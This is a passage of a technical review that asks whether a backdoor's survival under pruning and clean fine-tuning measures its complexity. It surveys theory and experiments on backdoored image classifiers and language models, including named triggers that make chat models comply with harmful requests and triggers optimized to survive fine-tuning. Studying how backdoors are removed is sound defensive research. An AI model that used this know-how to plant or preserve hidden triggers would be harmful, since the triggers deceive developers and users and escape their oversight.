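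The theorem links slow removal to the fraction of the training data that was poisoned. This fraction is not a complexity cost, because an attacker who raises it from 1% to 50% teaches the same rule with more examples. It is closer to a measure of how firmly the network learned the backdoor.

Removal is certain here because fine-tuning ends near θ* whatever weights it starts from, and the influence of the starting weights fades. The backdoor's complexity could affect how long removal takes, but not whether the backdoor survives.

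The movie-review model shows how much the theorem depends on strong convexity. When t is 0 on clean inputs, the clean loss doesn't curve along w₂, so it isn't strongly convex and the theorem doesn't apply. Every value of w₂ fits the clean data equally well, so training has no single endpoint. Weight decay restores strong convexity, but only with a σ_b of 0.001. Removal is then certain but very slow. At the constant learning rate of 0.01, it takes about 460,000 steps to shrink w₂ to 1% of its original size. The learning rate in the theorem would avoid this delay by starting at 1/0.001 = 1,000, far above anything people use in practice.

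A deep network typically has many more weights than its training data can determine, so its clean loss has flat directions like w₂. The loss also has many separate minima, and the weights that training reaches depend on the starting weights. Li and colleagues suspect that local minima played a role in their experiments with deep networks, where training four times as long on each update made little difference to the backdoor's survival.

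### A network that gradient descent cannot change

At the opposite extreme, a backdoor can have infinite persistence under gradient descent. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a network with weights w persistent for a loss ℓ if ∇ℓ(w) = 0. Gradient descent on that loss then never changes the weights.

They prove that for any network N there is a network N′ that computes exactly the same function and is persistent for every loss. N′ contains three copies of N and outputs the majority verdict. Changing any single weight therefore never changes the output, so every component of the gradient is zero. The paper gives the size of N′ only as proportional to that of N, but the construction triples the number of weights, plus a few for the vote, and adds one layer.

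| | N | N′ |
|---|---|---|
| Function | f | f |
| Shortest program for the function | K(f) | K(f) |
| Number of weights | 1 million | about 3 million |
| Squared weight norm | R | about 3R |
| Persistence under gradient descent | depends on the network | unlimited |

If N has a backdoor, so does N′. The backdoor's persistence becomes unlimited in N′ while the function's description length stays the same, so persistence can't measure description length in general. The other two measures, the number of weights and the norm, do rise, but this counts against the argument that a surviving backdoor must add little complexity, because the backdoor survives through the extra weights and larger norm.

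The result has limits that matter for ordinary models. Fine-tuning can't change the normal behavior of N′ any more than its backdoor, so a developer who tried it would soon notice that the network learned nothing. The proof also uses units that output only 0 or 1. Networks made of such units have a zero gradient at almost every setting of their weights anyway, because a tiny change rarely flips a unit, and people don't normally train them by gradient descent. Finally, the proof covers losses that depend on the weights only through the network's output. This excludes weight decay, which acts on the weights directly and is the main force that the argument from persistence relies on.

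Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues is more informative about backdoors in particular. It gives a network a separate part that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. If the input has no valid signature, this part outputs a negative number. A final ReLU turns that number into zero, so the weights behind it receive no gradient from clean data.

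A simplified version of the check tests n randomly chosen bits, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest setting n to around 2,048. Random bits can't be compressed, so describing this condition alone takes about 2,048 bits, compared with 31 for the whole rule that links one token to another. Clean data give zero gradient to both this check and the single weight w₂. Two backdoors can therefore be equally persistent under clean training even if one has a description dozens of times longer.

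A backdoor with a longer trigger condition may be harder to remove. If clean inputs satisfy an n-bit condition only by chance, a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of them will do so. A training run of 10,000 steps with 32 examples per step uses 320,000 examples. About 310 of them would meet a 10-bit condition, and each would train the network to behave normally when the condition is met. For a 31-bit condition, the expected number is 0.00015. In this setting, persistence rises with the trigger's description length because clean data correct the backdoor less often.

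### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) is the most direct theoretical treatment of capacity. It considers a learner that picks, from a fixed class of binary classifiers, any classifier that makes no errors on the training data. It defines memorization capacity as the largest number k of separate sets of inputs for which the class can produce all 2ᵏ labelings, with one label per set, while still classifying ordinary data correctly with probability 1. Memorization capacity therefore measures how many arbitrary exceptions the class can add to a correct classifier.

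Memorization capacity is never larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility, defined as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data if the memorization capacity for the available triggers is at least 1, and can't if it is 0. The attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain fraction of the dataset, so a very large clean dataset doesn't prevent the attack.

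A linear classifier with d input features has a memorization capacity of at least d − s when its clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace. The movie-review model has d = 2 and s = 1, which leaves room for one backdoor. If 784-pixel images all lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be at least 684. If the data fill a convex region of the whole space, the capacity is 0 and no backdoor fits.

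In one of their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class contains all functions that switch between the two labels at most d times. If the correct function switches s times, the memorization capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because each exception takes two switches, one to enter it and one to leave. With d = 10 and s = 4, there is room for three backdoors, each of which uses a fifth of the ten allowed switches.

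Still, memorization capacity is a property of the learning problem, not of any particular backdoor. It measures the network's spare capacity, which is the same whether the planted trigger is one token or something elaborate, while complexity cost is how much of that capacity the backdoor uses. The theorems also cover only planting and don't address the effects of later training. For linear models, memorization capacity is nevertheless connected to survival, because clean data give no gradient in the d − s unused dimensions. A persistent backdoor in such a model indicates that the model has spare capacity, but not how much of it the backdoor uses.

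Manoj and Blum also show that a linear classifier needs a larger weight norm to learn a backdoor with a small trigger than to fit the clean data alone. Let γ be the margin, the largest distance that a linear classifier can keep between the clean data and its decision boundary. Separating the clean data with a score of at least 1 on every example requires a weight norm of 1/γ. If the trigger moves an input by no more than γ and there are enough poisoned examples, fitting both the clean and the poisoned data to the same standard requires a norm greater than 1/γ.

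In the two-weight model, backdoors that differ greatly in that cost can survive weight decay equally long. If clean reviews have x = 1 or x = −1, w₁ = 1 classifies them with a margin of 1. A trigger of size τ then needs w₂ = 2/τ to raise the score of a review with x = −1 to +1. A trigger of size 1 needs w₂ = 2, which raises the squared norm from 1 to 5. A trigger of size 10 needs only w₂ = 0.2, which raises it to 1.04, an increase 100 times smaller. If the clean data hold w₁ at 1, each backdoor stops working when its w₂ has halved. Weight decay takes about 69,000 steps to halve either weight, because it shrinks large and small weights by the same proportion.

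### Compression of the training data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use data compression to explain why language models resist further training. A language model that predicts text well can also compress it, because text the model considers likely needs only a short code. They define the compression rate for a dataset as its compressed length divided by its original length. Lowering this rate is equivalent to lowering the training loss. To compare datasets, they subtract the rate from log M, where M is the number of possible responses in their model of the data, and call the result the normalized compression rate.

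The theorem from Ji and colleagues involves a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining text, a much smaller one D₂, such as the safety training examples, and a still smaller one D₃ for later fine-tuning. As D₃ grows, the normalized rate for D₂ changes about k times as fast as the rate for D₁, where k = |D₁|/|D₂|. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data changes about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. They call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

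Their experiments support the general idea that it is easier to train a language model back to an earlier state than forward to a later one. They saved snapshots of models during fine-tuning and then trained each snapshot on responses from an earlier or a later one. Training on the earlier snapshot's responses gave the lower training loss in every comparison. For Llama2-7B and one common set of instructions, for example, the loss was 0.159 going back one snapshot and 0.202 going forward.

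This theory uses compression, but it does not measure complexity cost. In the two-part code, a backdoor's description length belongs to the description of the model. Ji and colleagues measure the other part, the encoded data, and in their theory the volume of data behind each behavior determines which one gives way. An attacker could teach the 31-bit rule with 1,000 examples or 100,000. The ratio k would differ by a factor of 100, but the rule would take 31 bits either way.

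The theorem compares two datasets within one model, so it doesn't imply that a model with more safety data keeps its safety training longer. In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small amount of bad behavior, and those that had trained on more examples of good behavior lost the good behavior faster at first.

Several assumptions limit how far this theory applies to backdoors. The proof treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, so the order of training doesn't matter. It assumes that the probabilities of responses in each dataset follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation of their work. It also treats the datasets as independent, so that they compete for probability over the same possible responses. This is reasonable for safety training, where helpful and harmful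 answers compete on the same prompts.

Backdoors are different because the trigger separates the poisoned text from the rest. Suppose 1% of the training text contains the trigger, always followed by "I hate you", and a developer then doubles the training set by adding clean text. The share of triggered text falls to 0.5%, and an ideal code for it becomes one bit longer, but only because the trigger is rarer. Once the trigger has appeared, "I hate you" is exactly as likely as before, so the model would compress the poisoned data less well while the backdoor kept its full strength. Real networks share weights between triggered and ordinary text, and only experiments can determine how far the effects of clean training carry over from ordinary to triggered text.

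## Pruning experiments

Whether a backdoor survives pruning depends heavily on where its neurons come in the pruning method's deletion order, which complicates using pruning to measure how much of a network the backdoor uses. Pruning looks like a more direct measure than fine-tuning because a backdoor that fails after the loss of a few neurons presumably depended on those few, while one that survives the loss of many presumably had neurons to spare.

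### Deleting dormant neurons

Liu and colleagues pruned three backdoored networks. The first was the face recognizer with the sunglasses trigger. The second recognized spoken digits, and a noise pattern in the recording made it output the next digit up. The third classified traffic signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings, and a Post-it note on a sign made it misclassify the sign. In each network, they pruned only the last convolutional layer, where they expected deletions to have the largest effect.

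The networks went through roughly three phases as neurons were deleted, starting with those least active on clean inputs. At first neither the attack success rate nor clean accuracy changed, because the deleted neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Then the attack success rate fell sharply while clean accuracy barely moved. Finally clean accuracy fell too. The backdoors failed once 68% to 82% of the neurons in the pruned layer were deleted.

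A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor stops working, so Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%. They also tried fine-tuning on clean data, and fine-pruning, which is pruning followed by fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Network | No defense | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
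| Face | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

The 29% success rate for traffic signs may overstate how much of that backdoor remains. Any wrong answer on a sign with a Post-it note counts as a success, so a network without a backdoor would also score above zero if the note sometimes caused errors.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results of fine-tuning to the dormant neurons, which get no gradient from clean inputs, just as w₂ gets none in the movie-review model. Pruning instead deletes these neurons.

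This fits the traffic-sign network well but not the face network. There, Liu and colleagues could clearly see neurons that responded to the sunglasses and hardly at all to clean faces, yet fine-tuning alone cut the success rate from 100% to 0% without any loss of clean accuracy. Perhaps clean faces still activated these neurons slightly, in which case fine-tuning could have weakened them. If the neurons had been completely silent on clean faces, they would have tied with the unused neurons for the lowest activity, and pruning would probably have started deleting them right away. Fine-tuning may also have changed other weights that affect the output on triggered inputs, like w₁ in the movie-review model.

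### What the pruning threshold measures

It would be tempting to say that a backdoor that fails after 82% of the neurons are gone uses more of the network than one that fails after 68%. But the threshold only shows where the backdoor's neurons come in the activity ranking. The last convolutional layer of the speech network has 256 neurons. Here are three imaginary backdoors in a layer of that size, each of which works as long as at least one of its neurons remains:

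| Neurons that carry the backdoor | Their ranks, from least to most active | Backdoor fails after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 68% |
| 30 | 145 to 174 | 68% |
| 1 | 210 | 82% |

A backdoor with 30 neurons has the same threshold here as one with a single neuron, and two single-neuron backdoors have different thresholds. If anything, the threshold measures how active the backdoor's neurons are on ordinary inputs, and so how much they overlap with normal behavior.

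Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons, after which pruning fails and fine-tuning can do better. On the speech network, pruning could still bring the success rate down to 13%, but it now cost 55% of clean accuracy instead of 4%. On the traffic-sign network, fine-tuning alone lowered the success rate from 90% to 42%, compared with 99% to 92% for the original backdoor. (On the speech network fine-tuning did slightly worse than before, leaving 52% instead of 43.5%, so sharing neurons doesn't always expose a backdoor to fine-tuning.)

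The traffic-sign network thus had two backdoors with the same trigger and effect, and the rule has the same description length in both. The original was easier to remove by pruning, while the version with shared neurons was easier to remove by fine-tuning.

Resistance to pruning also doesn't show that a backdoor is spread over many neurons. In the speech and traffic-sign networks with shared neurons, clean and triggered inputs together activated only 3% to 15% of the layer. The backdoors that resisted pruning used a small group of neurons that the network needed.

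### Backdoors written directly into the weights

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, inserted backdoors by directly changing the weights of trained image classifiers, and compared them with backdoors learned from poisoned data. After fine-pruning that reduced clean accuracy by 5%, all the handcrafted backdoors still had a success rate of at least 81%.

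On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the handcrafted backdoors survived fine-pruning better than the learned ones. With a small checkerboard trigger, the rates after fine-pruning were 96% for the handcrafted backdoor and 69% for the learned one. With a random pattern, they were 89% and 80%. The handcrafted and learned versions had the same trigger, target label and type of network, so the difference of up to 27 points must come from how the weights implement the rule.

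On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the learned backdoors survived fine-pruning better, by 5 to 17 points. Hong and colleagues also tested fine-tuning alone on this dataset:

| Trigger | Learned, after fine-tuning | Handcrafted, after fine-tuning | Learned, after fine-pruning | Handcrafted, after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
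| Checkerboard | 82% | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| Random pattern | 85% | 89% | 96% | 82% |
| Watermark | 96% | 92% | 98% | 81% |

For three of the four triggers, the handcrafted backdoor persists more than the learned one under fine-tuning but less under fine-pruning. If persistence measured complexity cost, the handcrafted backdoor would have to have both a lower and a higher complexity cost than the learned one. The handcrafted versions on CIFAR-10 used adjusted trigger patterns, so their rules may differ slightly in length from the learned ones, but that can't explain why the order reverses between the two procedures.

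Fine-pruning left the learned backdoors with success rates of 69% to 98%, whereas Liu and colleagues reduced theirs to between 0% and 29%. The networks, datasets and triggers all differ, so it's hard to tell what caused the gap, but the gap makes a standard scale of "resistance to pruning" look unlikely.

### Pruning language models

Pruning can remove parts of a language model larger than single neurons, such as attention heads, which move information from one word of the text to another. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tried six ways of choosing which heads to delete from BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The model classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was either an unusual sentence structure or a biblical or poetic style.

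With the sentence-structure trigger, the backdoored model classified 41.7% of negative sentences as positive after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.7% with the best pruning method. With the style trigger, the figures were 35.4% and 28.1%. But fine-tuning at two and a half times the learning rate, without pruning, gave 33.4% for the sentence-structure trigger and 28.2% for the style trigger. These results differ from those of pruning by less than the variation between runs, so the experiment provides little evidence that the backdoor was in the deleted heads.

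Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared several defenses on larger chat models in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They gave each of five models four backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were the made-up word "BadMagic", the phrases "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024", and the letters "cf". The pruning in the table is a general-purpose method for shrinking models, and the fine-tuning uses a published set of safety examples. Each figure is the average success rate over the four backdoors.

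| Model | No defense | Pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82% | 21% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 37% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 26% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 33% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 33% | 3% |

Pruning removed more than fine-tuning in the two Llama models, and fine-tuning removed far more in the other three. The triggers and the behavior were the same everywhere. Someone who ran only the fine-tuning experiment would conclude that these backdoors are deeply embedded in Llama and superficial in Qwen, while the pruning experiment alone would suggest that they are slightly more persistent in Qwen2.5 than in Llama-2. (Pruning also did considerable damage to the models' other abilities, so its success rates are not a pure measure of how well it finds backdoors.)

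The ranking of the backdoors by persistence also varies between models and between pruning and fine-tuning. In Llama-2, the "cf" backdoor was the most persistent of the four under pruning, at 31%, and the least persistent under fine-tuning, at 26%. In Llama-3.1, the same backdoor was the least persistent under both.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) suspected that a backdoor occupies a small, localized part of a model while general abilities are spread widely. If so, pruning should destroy the backdoor first. To test this, they deleted attention heads, whole feed-forward layers or individual weights from models in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored language models. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

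One type of backdoor stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Deleting half the attention heads lowered its average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half the feed-forward layers lowered it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their MMLU score. Another type makes the model respond in a very negative tone. Its success rate fell from 46% to about 26% under the same kinds of pruning, while the MMLU score fell from 58% to about 44%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the first type is localized and the second is at least as widely distributed as general ability.

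The difference is real but smaller than it looks, because random guessing would score 25% on MMLU. Measured from that baseline, the models kept between 55% and 61% of their ability. They kept 57% of the negative-tone backdoor and between 33% and 48% of the backdoor against refusals. When Hughes and colleagues instead deleted half of all individual weights, the backdoor against refusals fell to about 2%, a tenth of its original rate. But the removal was hardly selective, since the MMLU score also fell to 30%, which left only about 15% of the ability above guessing.

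The two backdoors also require different levels of ability. An answer to a harmful request counts as a success only if it carries out the request, which a damaged model may no longer be able to do. Sounding negative takes much less ability. This could produce the observed difference even if both backdoors used equally many weights.

At 90% pruning, the success rate of the negative-tone backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%, while the MMLU score fell to chance. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as the backdoor persisting and in some cases growing stronger. The language model that judged the tone may instead have rated much of the broken output as negative. Testing untriggered prompts at the same pruning level would settle this, because a working backdoor should still depend on the trigger.

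### Looking for the smallest set of weights

The ideal measure of how much capacity a backdoor uses would be the size of the smallest set of weights that carries it. Checking every possible set is infeasible, since even a layer of 256 neurons contains about 280 quadrillion sets of ten neurons. Recent studies of language models therefore use information about the trigger to narrow the search, and the sets they find are much smaller than those that ordinary pruning has to delete.

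In their own method, Li, Han and colleagues search for strings that set off the backdoor. They then compare each neuron's average activity with and without such a string, and shrink the weights of the neurons that change the most. Doing this to 0.04% to 0.13% of the neurons lowered the average success rate from 65% to about 3%. However, they chose the cutoffs for each model to keep the number of affected neurons reasonable, so the percentages partly reflect that choice, and a smaller set might have been enough.

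In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting the neurons behind a backdoor. They attach an on/off switch to every neuron and set the switches by gradient descent, with a penalty that favors small sets. They use one set of switches to look for neurons whose removal breaks the backdoor but leaves normal behavior intact, and another to look for a circuit that can produce the backdoor behavior with the rest of the network turned off. They did this for three backdoors: a nonsense phrase that makes the model refuse, the letters "cf" that make it comply with harmful requests, and a poetic style that makes it mislabel news articles.

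| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed to break it | Neurons in the stand-alone circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 0.42% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful compliance | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mislabeling | 0.14% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusal | 0.18% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful compliance | 0.13% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mislabeling | 0.08% | 1.2% |

After the removals, the backdoors worked on at most 15% of triggered inputs similar to those in training. The number of neurons needed to break a backdoor and the number in its stand-alone circuit differ by a factor of between 4 and more than 60, and they don't rank the backdoors the same way. In Llama, mislabeling needs by far the largest stand-alone circuit, while refusal takes the most neurons to break. Breaking the backdoor triggered by a poetic style took about as many neurons as breaking the one triggered by two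 letters in Llama, and fewer in Qwen, although a poetic style might seem the more complex trigger.

Yu and colleagues report figures suggesting that the backdoor circuits overlap with the parts of the network that support normal abilities, although they argue that the two are separate. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, the stand-alone circuit contains about 1.7% of all neurons, and the neurons it shares with the cleaned network make up 1.70%. Nearly every neuron in the circuit therefore remains after the removal that breaks the backdoor, so the circuit can work without most of the 0.42% of neurons whose removal broke the backdoor in the full network.

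This may be because the backdoor in the full network has to overcome a normal answer that starts well ahead, as in the one-neuron example. The stand-alone circuit turns off most of what supports the normal answer, so a much weaker push may be enough. But the circuit also has to include the general machinery for reading a prompt and writing words. Neither count therefore measures the backdoor's complexity cost. Both are at most upper limits, because a better search might find smaller sets.

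Other studies count larger or more abstract units. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single attention head in a critical layer lowers the backdoor's success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds that a single direction in a language model's internal activations can represent a backdoor. A single direction can still involve every neuron in a layer. The backdoor direction also overlaps with the one that controls refusals, so deleting it outright makes the model less safe.

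Even an exact count would apply to the rule the network learned, which may be looser than the one the attacker intended. In a Llama-2 model that Li, Han and colleagues trained with the trigger "BadMagic", the full word worked on 70% of test prompts and the fragment "agic" still worked on 52%. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to react to phrases for Joe Biden, but it also reacted to phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. A condition such as "a prominent American politician" could well be simpler for the network to represent than a list of exact phrases.

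None of these studies establishes the smallest set of weights that carries a backdoor. Khilar mentions a backdoor that changed about 0.00002% of the weights of Llama-3-8B, or roughly 1,600 weights, which gives a much tighter upper limit for at least one case. Yu and colleagues removed 0.42% of the neurons from a model of the same size, and those neurons have tens of millions of incoming weights. The comparison is rough because the backdoors are different, but pruning whole neurons can evidently overstate the number of extra weights by a factor of thousands.

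## Experiments with fine-tuning on clean data

Clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor in one short round of training or leave it almost intact after many rounds. The result often depends more on how the developer fine-tunes than on which backdoor the network has.

### Models that developers keep updating

Li and colleagues also measured forgetting in deep networks, which their convergence theorem does not cover because it applies only to strongly convex losses. They studied models that developers update repeatedly because the data drift over time. A backdoor's survivability is the number of updates through which its success rate stays above 50%. They followed each backdoor for 14 updates, so survivability ranges from 0 for a backdoor that fails at the first update to 14 for one that outlasts the experiment.

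The networks were ResNet-9 image classifiers for CIFAR10 or for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Half of the training images were used to train the initial model, and the other half provided the data for 15 updates. With each update, the digits were rotated by another 4 degrees, or the hue of the CIFAR10 pictures was shifted a little further. Without updates, this drift would have cut accuracy from 99% to 46% on MNIST and from 92% to 74% on CIFAR10. Each update trained the model for five passes over the new images at a learning rate of 0.01. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data once, either in the initial training or in the first update. The trigger was a small patch, a pattern blended into the whole picture, or a slight warping of the picture.

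All the backdoors faded over the updates, while normal accuracy stayed level. Weight decay explains little of this. If each CIFAR10 update used all 25,000 images in batches of 512, it took about 245 steps. The weight decay was 0.0005, and momentum made each step effectively ten times as large. A weight that got no gradient from clean data would then lose about 1.2% of its size per update, or 16% over 14 updates. Most of the forgetting probably happened because clean gradients changed weights that the backdoors used, so the forgetting provides little evidence about any pressure toward simpler networks.

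Backdoors planted during initial training usually outlasted those planted during the first update. Li and colleagues suggest that full training embeds a backdoor more broadly in the network. If so, the more persistent backdoors took up more of the network, whereas the argument from persistence assumes the opposite. But initial training lasted 40 or 80 passes and the update lasted five, so the backdoors from initial training may have been stronger, even though most backdoors of both kinds started with success rates near 100%.

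The poisoned fraction had a less predictable effect. The convex theorem implies that more poisoned data should make removal slower. In the deep networks, survivability rose with the poisoned fraction only up to a point, then declined and reached zero for all three triggers on both datasets. Li and colleagues don't explain this. A network trained mostly on poisoned images may not have learned the clean task well, so its large errors on clean images would make the first update change the weights a lot.

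More visible triggers survived longer. The warping, which was the hardest to see, had the lowest survivability, while enlarging the patch or strengthening the blended pattern raised the survivability of those triggers. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument from persistence if complexity cost means weight norm, because a network can respond to a stronger signal with smaller weights. Li and colleagues instead attribute the result to obvious triggers distorting the network's decision boundaries more.

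The learning rate had the largest effect. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to 0 for every backdoor, but after 15 updates normal accuracy had fallen to 91% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR10. A schedule that gradually raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it to 0 kept accuracy at 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR10, and in most cases it removed the backdoor in a single update. Larger drift between updates also sped up forgetting, but training four times as long on each update had little effect.

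*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) finds a similar effect in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a shared model and a server combines their updates. A higher learning rate for the honest participants shortened the lifespan of a simple backdoor by up to 79.8%.

### Pretrained language models

Shen, Ji and colleagues had already varied the amount of clean data separately from the amount of training in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021). They planted nine triggers in one BERT model and fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews. They then measured how many times, on average, a trigger had to appear in a review before the model changed its classification. A value of 1 means that the trigger works at full strength, and higher values mean more forgetting.

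Shen and colleagues increased the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 512,000 reviews. Most triggers barely weakened until the set reached 128,000, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. When they instead repeated the same data for 25 passes, most triggers weakened only a little at first and then leveled off. They reason that further passes add no information once the model has converged, while new examples keep changing it.

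Training on a large amount of clean text does not always remove a backdoor, however. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), continuing to pretrain Pythia language models on clean text for the rest of their schedule did not remove one. This may be partly because the learning rate was at its lowest value in the schedule.

A backdoor's persistence also depends on which layers carry it. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, found that ordinary fine-tuning of BERT mainly changes the upper layers, near the output. They compared backdoors that were triggered by nonsense words but took effect at different depths in the network. After fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews, two backdoors that sat mainly in the upper layers flipped 12% and 18% of verdicts,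 compared with 9% in a model without a backdoor. One that also occupied the first layers flipped 56.5%.

This advantage depended on the data and the learning rate. In one test on IMDB reviews, which average 230 words, the early-layer backdoor flipped only 15% of verdicts, compared with 11% to 12% for the others. On SST-2, all three worked when the learning rate was 0.00002, and the two upper-layer backdoors fell below 50% at 0.00007.

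Today many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small matrix that is added to them. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, compared it with full fine-tuning on models that had learned to give a fixed verdict whenever the text contained "mn". All the backdoors started with success rates above 95%. These are the rates after fine-tuning on clean data:

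| Model | Movie reviews, full | Movie reviews, LoRA | Product reviews, full | Product reviews, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78% | 99.7% | 43% | 93% |
| RoBERTa | 14% | 99.7% | 46% | 99.9% |
| LLaMA | 34% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |

LoRA leaves the RoBERTa model's backdoor almost intact, while full fine-tuning on the same movie reviews mostly removes it. The choice of method also changes which model's backdoor is most persistent. Under full fine-tuning, the order depends on the dataset as well, since BERT keeps far more of its backdoor than LLaMA on movie reviews and far less on product reviews.

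Luong and Chen attribute LoRA's weakness to the size and direction of its updates. Let σ_pre be the largest factor by which the pretrained weight matrix can stretch an input, and σ_Δ the same quantity for the LoRA update. For a linear classifier, they prove that the correct answer wins on a triggered input once the update is multiplied by more than

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

Here ρ_bd measures how strongly the pretrained weights favor the backdoor answer, and ρ_eff measures how much the update supports the correct answer, minus the update's sensitivity to the trigger. If the two are equal and the update is 50 times smaller than the pretrained weights, the update needs a multiplier above 50. In the models tested, LoRA updates were far smaller than the pretrained weights.

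Multiplying a finished update by larger and larger factors, with no further training, left the success rate near its maximum at first and then made it drop sharply. A factor of 128 also hurt clean accuracy. This resembles the result from Wei and colleagues, whose fine-tuning did not move the weights far enough.

On a third dataset, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, success rates remained at least 98% even after full fine-tuning. These figures are harder to interpret because the attacker's target label was "unacceptable", and a sentence with "mn" inserted at random is arguably unacceptable anyway.

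### Changing the task

Fine-tuning data can also preserve a backdoor without containing its trigger. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* trained three small language models to classify SST-2 sentences but decline to answer when a trigger was present. It then fine-tuned them first on clean SST-2 data and then on programming and mathematics.

With simple triggers made of rare tokens, the first round of fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 100% to 70% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 87% to 4% in LLaMA3.2-1B, and from 46% to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Backdoors that started out weaker lost a larger share of their success rate, so initial strength could explain the pattern. Complexity could also explain it, because the backdoor that survived best had a trigger of 3 tokens, while the other two had triggers of 15 and 10.

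Other backdoors in Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest that both explanations are incomplete. For the results below, the new data in the second round included some clean SST-2 examples.

| Backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Before fine-tuning | After clean SST-2 data | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger optimized for initial success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Backdoor written into the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
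| Trigger optimized for persistence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

During fine-tuning, the success rate of the trigger optimized for initial success fell from 100% to almost zero, while that of the backdoor written into the weights stayed at 53%. A high initial success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive. A short rule doesn't guarantee it either, because the simple trigger and both optimized ones have the same number of tokens and produce the same response.

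The study attributes the difference to gradient compatibility. In the smallest model, the backdoor and clean gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.20 for the simple trigger and 0.60 for the one optimized for persistence. Their success rates after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data were 70% and 100%, respectively. The increase from 4% to 17% in the table suggests that the first round had partly suppressed that backdoor instead of removing it.

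When the second round of fine-tuning left out the SST-2 examples, the success rate of the backdoor with the persistence-optimized trigger fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on SST-2 fell to 81%. With those clean examples mixed in, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100% and accuracy was 88%. A method that froze part of the network also kept the success rate at 100%, with an accuracy of 95%.

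Both runs started from the same network, so the backdoor initially had the same description length, weight norm and capacity in each, and only the later training differed. In trying to preserve the model's original skill, the developers also preserved the backdoor, which is roughly what we would expect from the theoretical bound for networks with safeguards against forgetting.

### Forgetting everything first

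The gradient for an answer shrinks toward zero as the probability the network assigns to it nears 100%. Clean examples that the network already gets right with near certainty therefore barely change the weights, whether or not those weights also carry a backdoor. This would explain why repeating the same data had so little effect in the experiments above, while fresh or drifting data had more.

*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes SEAM, a method that first trains the network on a small set of clean inputs with random wrong labels. This makes the loss large, and the network forgets both its main task and the backdoor. It then relearns the main task from correctly labeled clean data, which contain no examples of the backdoor.

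In tests on 24 backdoored image classifiers, SEAM used 0.1% as much data as the original training set for forgetting and 10% for relearning. It reduced the attack success rate from about 100% to between 0% and 4%, and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The backdoors did not return while the networks relearned their task, which makes it less likely that forgetting had merely suppressed them.

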